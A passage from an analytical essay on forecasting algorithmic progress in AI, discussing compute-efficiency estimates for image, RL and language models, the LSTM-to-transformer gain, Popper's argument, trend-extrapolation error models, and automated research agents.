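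The effort going into AI was growing at the same time. Private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. Hernandez and Brown also cite economists who found that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A steady rate of progress may therefore need a steadily growing number of researchers, so a forecaster who extends the trend is also assuming that their funding will keep growing.

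### Go and Dota 2

Hernandez and Brown give two examples from RL, both showing much faster progress. AlphaZero learned Go with about 4.4 times fewer FLOPs than its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, and matched its performance after 390,000 of 700,000 training steps. Multiplying 4.4 by 700,000/390,000 gives an eightfold gain in about a year.

The other example is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team battle game Dota 2 in April 2019. Two months later, a second agent called Rerun had reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report about 770 petaflop/s-days for OpenAI Five and 150 for Rerun, a ratio of 5.1. (A petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.) By the end of its training, Rerun won more than 98 percent of its games against OpenAI Five, so it must have matched OpenAI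 Five's skill with even less compute.

A fivefold gain in two months is a doubling every 25 days, or about 25,000-fold in a year, but that rate is not a sound basis for extrapolation. The original agent and Rerun both used PPO. During the ten months of the original run, the researchers changed the network, the rewards and the information the agent received, while the game's publisher kept changing the rules. They had to adapt the partly trained agent to these changes more than twenty times. Rerun started with the final version of everything, and Berner and colleagues say that they could not have trained it without the lessons of the first run. Most of the saving therefore came from not having to work out the design again. Hernandez and Brown note that both game results come from single groups working over short periods, and say that these results belong to a different regime from the trend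 in image recognition.

Efficiency gains are also hard to measure in RL because the comparison requires an older method that eventually reached the same target. DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, so nobody can calculate how many times more efficient Go-Explore was. Hernandez and Brown make a similar point about Go. They think a scaled-up DQN could easily have needed 1,000 or more times as much compute as AlphaGo. They conclude that their trend underestimates progress because it leaves out methods that made a result possible for the first time. Since those are the methods that end plateaus, forecasters can't use the trend to estimate how often plateaus will end.

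### Estimates for language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied the same idea to hundreds of language models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, who later challenged the result in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), summarise it as a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, with a doubling every eight months. This is faster than the doubling every one to two years that the 2024 study found to be common in other areas of computing.

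Later estimates mostly point to faster progress, but with a very wide range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, matching this rise through compute alone would mean multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

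The weakest part of the estimate is k, which Ho and colleagues could estimate only from three families of Llama models. A smaller k means that algorithms account for more of the progress, so the Llama 2 family implies a gain of 4 times a year and the Llama 3.1 family a gain of 20 times. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derived a rate from METR's time horizons, so its estimate includes the effects of RL, but it also had to rely on two families of open models to separate compute from algorithms.

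| Estimate | Evidence | Gain in efficiency per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times | None given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Hundreds of language models | 2.8 times | None given here |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | METR time horizons | 3.5 times | 1.9 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 |

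The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the rate of algorithmic progress at 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. Over three years, a rate of 3 times a year compounds to 27 times, and a rate of 60 to 216,000 times.

Total progress is much better measured than the share due to algorithms. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about as large as one year's rise. Someone who only wants to predict how good models will be can extend this trend without estimating how much of it is due to algorithms.

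A forecaster who extended the trend line at the start of September 2024, just before o1 appeared, would have underestimated the following year's progress only slightly. This is probably the best evidence that total progress is predictable, since the forecast would have been close without accounting for the most important new method of the period. But one year is a short test. Ho and colleagues also found that the trend may have steepened in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. If so, a forecast based on the old slope would be about one unit too low after three years. They are cautious about this break because their method also detected one in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none.

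### Two changes and most of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total gain of 21.7-fold, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold because the effects of some overlapped. The total stayed below 100-fold even when they included other studies' estimates for changes they hadn't tested.

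Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by repeating the comparison at several sizes. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time. The transformer replaced them, and its advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. A change in how developers divided compute between a larger model and more text also mattered more in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to the compute of a large 2023 training run, about 10²² FLOPs.

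| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times | 12% |

Together these make about 3,360, which is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. The difference could come from better data, many small improvements outside the study, or an error in the extrapolation. The largest networks in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and a small change in the measured slope for LSTMs would noticeably change the figure of 352. The two changes still account for most of the gain when the difference in slopes is 25 percent larger or smaller. The exact percentages matter less than the contrast with small models, for which the total gain may have been only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOPs.

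### A trend that needs growing compute

If a method's advantage grows with compute, measured efficiency can rise every year without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which developers train the same kind of modern transformer each year with more compute. Its efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to an ordinary transformer, with no growth. Both rates are correct, and they differ only because the reference model does.

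The 63 percent figure assumes that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models. By the same relationship, doubling compute each year would give algorithmic progress of only 27 percent a year, and constant compute would give none. The smooth historical trend is therefore a poor guide to a period when compute grows at a different rate. If compute growth slowed, algorithmic progress would slow too, even if researchers were as inventive as before.

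The finding also makes the trend less useful for predicting individual methods. A change that helps little at small scale may help the most at large scale, so a lab with limited compute could dismiss it. The offline RL experiments showed the same problem. The methods that did best with a billion transitions solved nothing on the 20-button puzzle when trained on a million.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute and looked for methods that would use it. If compute stopped growing, they might look for and find other kinds of improvement. The image-recognition trend gives this explanation some support. The compute needed to reach a fixed target fell, so growing compute can't explain the gain. Several of the record-holding networks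 came from research on models small enough for mobile phones, which shows that researchers who wanted efficiency at small scale found a good deal of it. This doesn't tell us how much remains to be found in language models or RL.

### Frequent small improvements and rare large ones

Overall progress is easier to predict when it comes from many small improvements than from a few large ones. Suppose an average year brings 40 small improvements, independently of one another. The number in a given year then typically differs from 40 by about 6, the square root of 40. A forecast of 40 will therefore usually be right to within about 15 percent, even if the forecaster can't predict any particular improvement.

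If one large improvement arrives every two years on average, the chance of none in a given year is e^(−0.5), or 61 percent. The chance of exactly one is 30 percent, and the chance of two or more is 9 percent. The chance of none in three years is 22 percent, so a gap that long would be unremarkable.

Suppose each small improvement raises compute efficiency by 2 percent and each large one raises it tenfold.

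| Period | Small improvements only | Large improvements only |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 34 to 46 arrive, for a gain of 2.0 to 2.5 times | Usually none or one, for a gain of 1 or 10 times |
| Ten years | 380 to 420 arrive, for a gain of 1,900 to 4,100 times | Usually 3 to 7, for a gain of 1,000 to 10 million times |

Large improvements are hard to forecast even with a long record. As the record grows, their average number per year becomes steadier, but the uncertainty about the total gain keeps growing. A historical chart may hide this uncertainty because it shows only the one sequence of discoveries that happened.

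Progress comes from both large and small improvements, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the large ones accounted for most of the progress in language-model pretraining over the decade, at least at the scale of the biggest runs. They also cite Epoch AI's estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At an average gain of 2.8 times a year, that change equals a little over two years of progress.

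Small improvements are also less independent than the example assumes. One discovery often leads to a series of refinements, and researchers tend to work on the same fashionable problems. If the 40 improvements came in eight groups of five, the yearly total would typically vary by 14 instead of 6.

### Popper's argument against predicting knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason to doubt such forecasts in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking the belief that history follows laws that let us foretell its course. In outline, his argument is:

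1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history, so far as it depends on new knowledge.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. If I could work out today what a scientist will discover next year, and show that it was correct, I would have made the discovery today, so it would no longer be next year's discovery. Popper thought this held for any predictor, including a calculating machine or a whole society of scientists, because no predictor can have its future results before it produces them.

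The argument seems right about the content of a discovery. Anyone who had fully described random network distillation in 2017, for example, would have invented it a year early. But the argument applies only to knowledge that nobody yet has. In the summer of 2024, people at OpenAI were already working on o1's training method, which outsiders had yet to discover.

But a forecast can contain much less information than the discovery itself. A mathematician may reasonably expect someone to prove a conjecture within ten years without having the proof, and the head of a patent office can estimate next year's applications without knowing a single invention. Similarly, someone can predict that training will need a third as much compute next year without knowing how to achieve it. So Popper's reason for the second step doesn't support it as a claim about every feature of the growth of knowledge. He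 allowed for this to some extent, saying that his argument did not rule out every kind of social prediction.

The reply shows only that forecasts of the rate are possible, and whether they are accurate is an empirical question. It also works best when no single discovery has a large effect on the rate. If progress over the next decade depends mainly on whether someone finds a successor to the transformer, and on how much better it is, then the rate depends on the content of one discovery. Popper's difficulty would then apply to forecasts of the rate in practice, even though his argument doesn't logically rule them out.

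### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend extrapolation on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. Their method uses only past costs, and assumes that the average yearly change in the logarithm of a technology's cost over the last few years will continue.

They treat cost as a random walk with a trend, so each year adds the usual change plus a random shock, and the shocks never wear off. If the forecaster has seen m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

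τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from error in the estimated slope, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. With ten past changes, the second term is a tenth of the first for a forecast one year ahead and equal to it for a forecast ten years ahead. Extending a trend for as long as it has been observed therefore doubles the squared error compared with knowing the trend exactly.

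To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from various past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only six years of data for each. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted. The squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, because good years tend to follow good years. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the formula gave realistic odds. It therefore succeeded at forecasting innovation in aggregate, including over periods when some of the trends changed.

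Farmer and Lafond's results are less reassuring for AI for two reasons. First, they started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the start of a technology's record doesn't know which group it will belong to. Second, the technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks.

Suppose that the efficiency of language-model training behaves like these technologies and grows 2.8-fold a year. That is faster than any of them, but extending the line that Farmer and Lafond fitted between speed and shocks gives a typical yearly shock of about 0.8 on a natural log scale. With ten years of data, the central forecast five years ahead is a gain of about 180-fold. Even without allowing for linked shocks, the range with a two-in-three chance of containing the result is about 20-fold to 1,700-fold.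 That is too wide for a lab to plan a budget around, though the forecast does rule out a standstill as the most likely outcome.

### Automated discovery of RL algorithms

Machines now do part of the work of discovering algorithms, which could change how quickly and regularly discoveries are made. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) used a computer to search for the learning rule, the part of an RL algorithm that determines how an agent changes after each experience. Human researchers normally design this rule. Here it was a neural network, and an outer training process adjusted it so that the agents using it would collect more reward.

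The search on 57 Atari games produced a rule called Disco57. It scored 13.86 on these games, averaged over the middle half of the results, and beat earlier human-designed rules. It also worked in games not used in the search, such as the dungeon game NetHack. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that Disco103, found by searching over a more varied set of environments, was stronger than Disco57.

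Automated search for update rules can have its own learning curve, with the quality of the rule on one axis and the environments or compute used to find it on the other. If the curve is regular, researchers could forecast how good the next rule will be without knowing what it will look like, much as they forecast an ordinary training run. Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods like this may lead the design of RL algorithms in future. But one improvement from using a broader set of environments doesn't establish a scaling law. People also chose the form of the rule and how agents would use it, and the search could find only rules of that form. Go-Explore, for example, stores places and returns to them, which changes how an agent collects experience, and a better update rule would not necessarily include that change.

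### Agents inside a research lab

OpenAI's figures concern research on language models and cover much more ordinary work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents had a 79 percent success rate at monitoring training runs but a 75 percent failure rate at writing the code that runs finished models. The researchers who used agents most spent up to $23,000 a day on them.

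Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast and must save researchers a lot of time, but the rate only measures completed work. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they may choose differently as the agents improve, so the rate may cover different kinds of tasks over time. An agent that monitors a training run well helps test an idea, but it may not have come up with the idea itself. OpenAI's task figures and the Disco results don't show how often automated research will produce a major new method, or whether it has increased the yearly gain in efficiency.

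More attempts could make large discoveries more regular. If automation raised their rate from one every two years to five a year, the chance of a year without any would fall from 61 percent to less than 1 percent. This assumes that ten times as many attempts bring ten times as many discoveries, which may not hold, since computer chip researchers needed ever more effort to keep the same pace of progress. The agents that Zhao and colleagues studied also went through long stretches without improvement, so adding agents may do more to smooth their average progress than to make any one agent's progress predictable.

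Compute may be a tighter limit than ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability is

C = min(A, T) · T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A alone to 1,000 changes nothing, because the better algorithms need more compute than the lab has. Raising T to 100 as well brings capability to 10,000, compared with 1,000 under the old algorithms. If progress worked this way, a burst of automated discoveries would improve models only as new data centres opened.

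Testing ideas takes compute too. Suppose a project spends 30 percent of its time writing code and 70 percent waiting for training runs. Agents that wrote the code instantly would make the project only about 1.4 times as fast. If the most valuable methods show their advantage only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, researchers can't avoid the wait by testing everything on small models.
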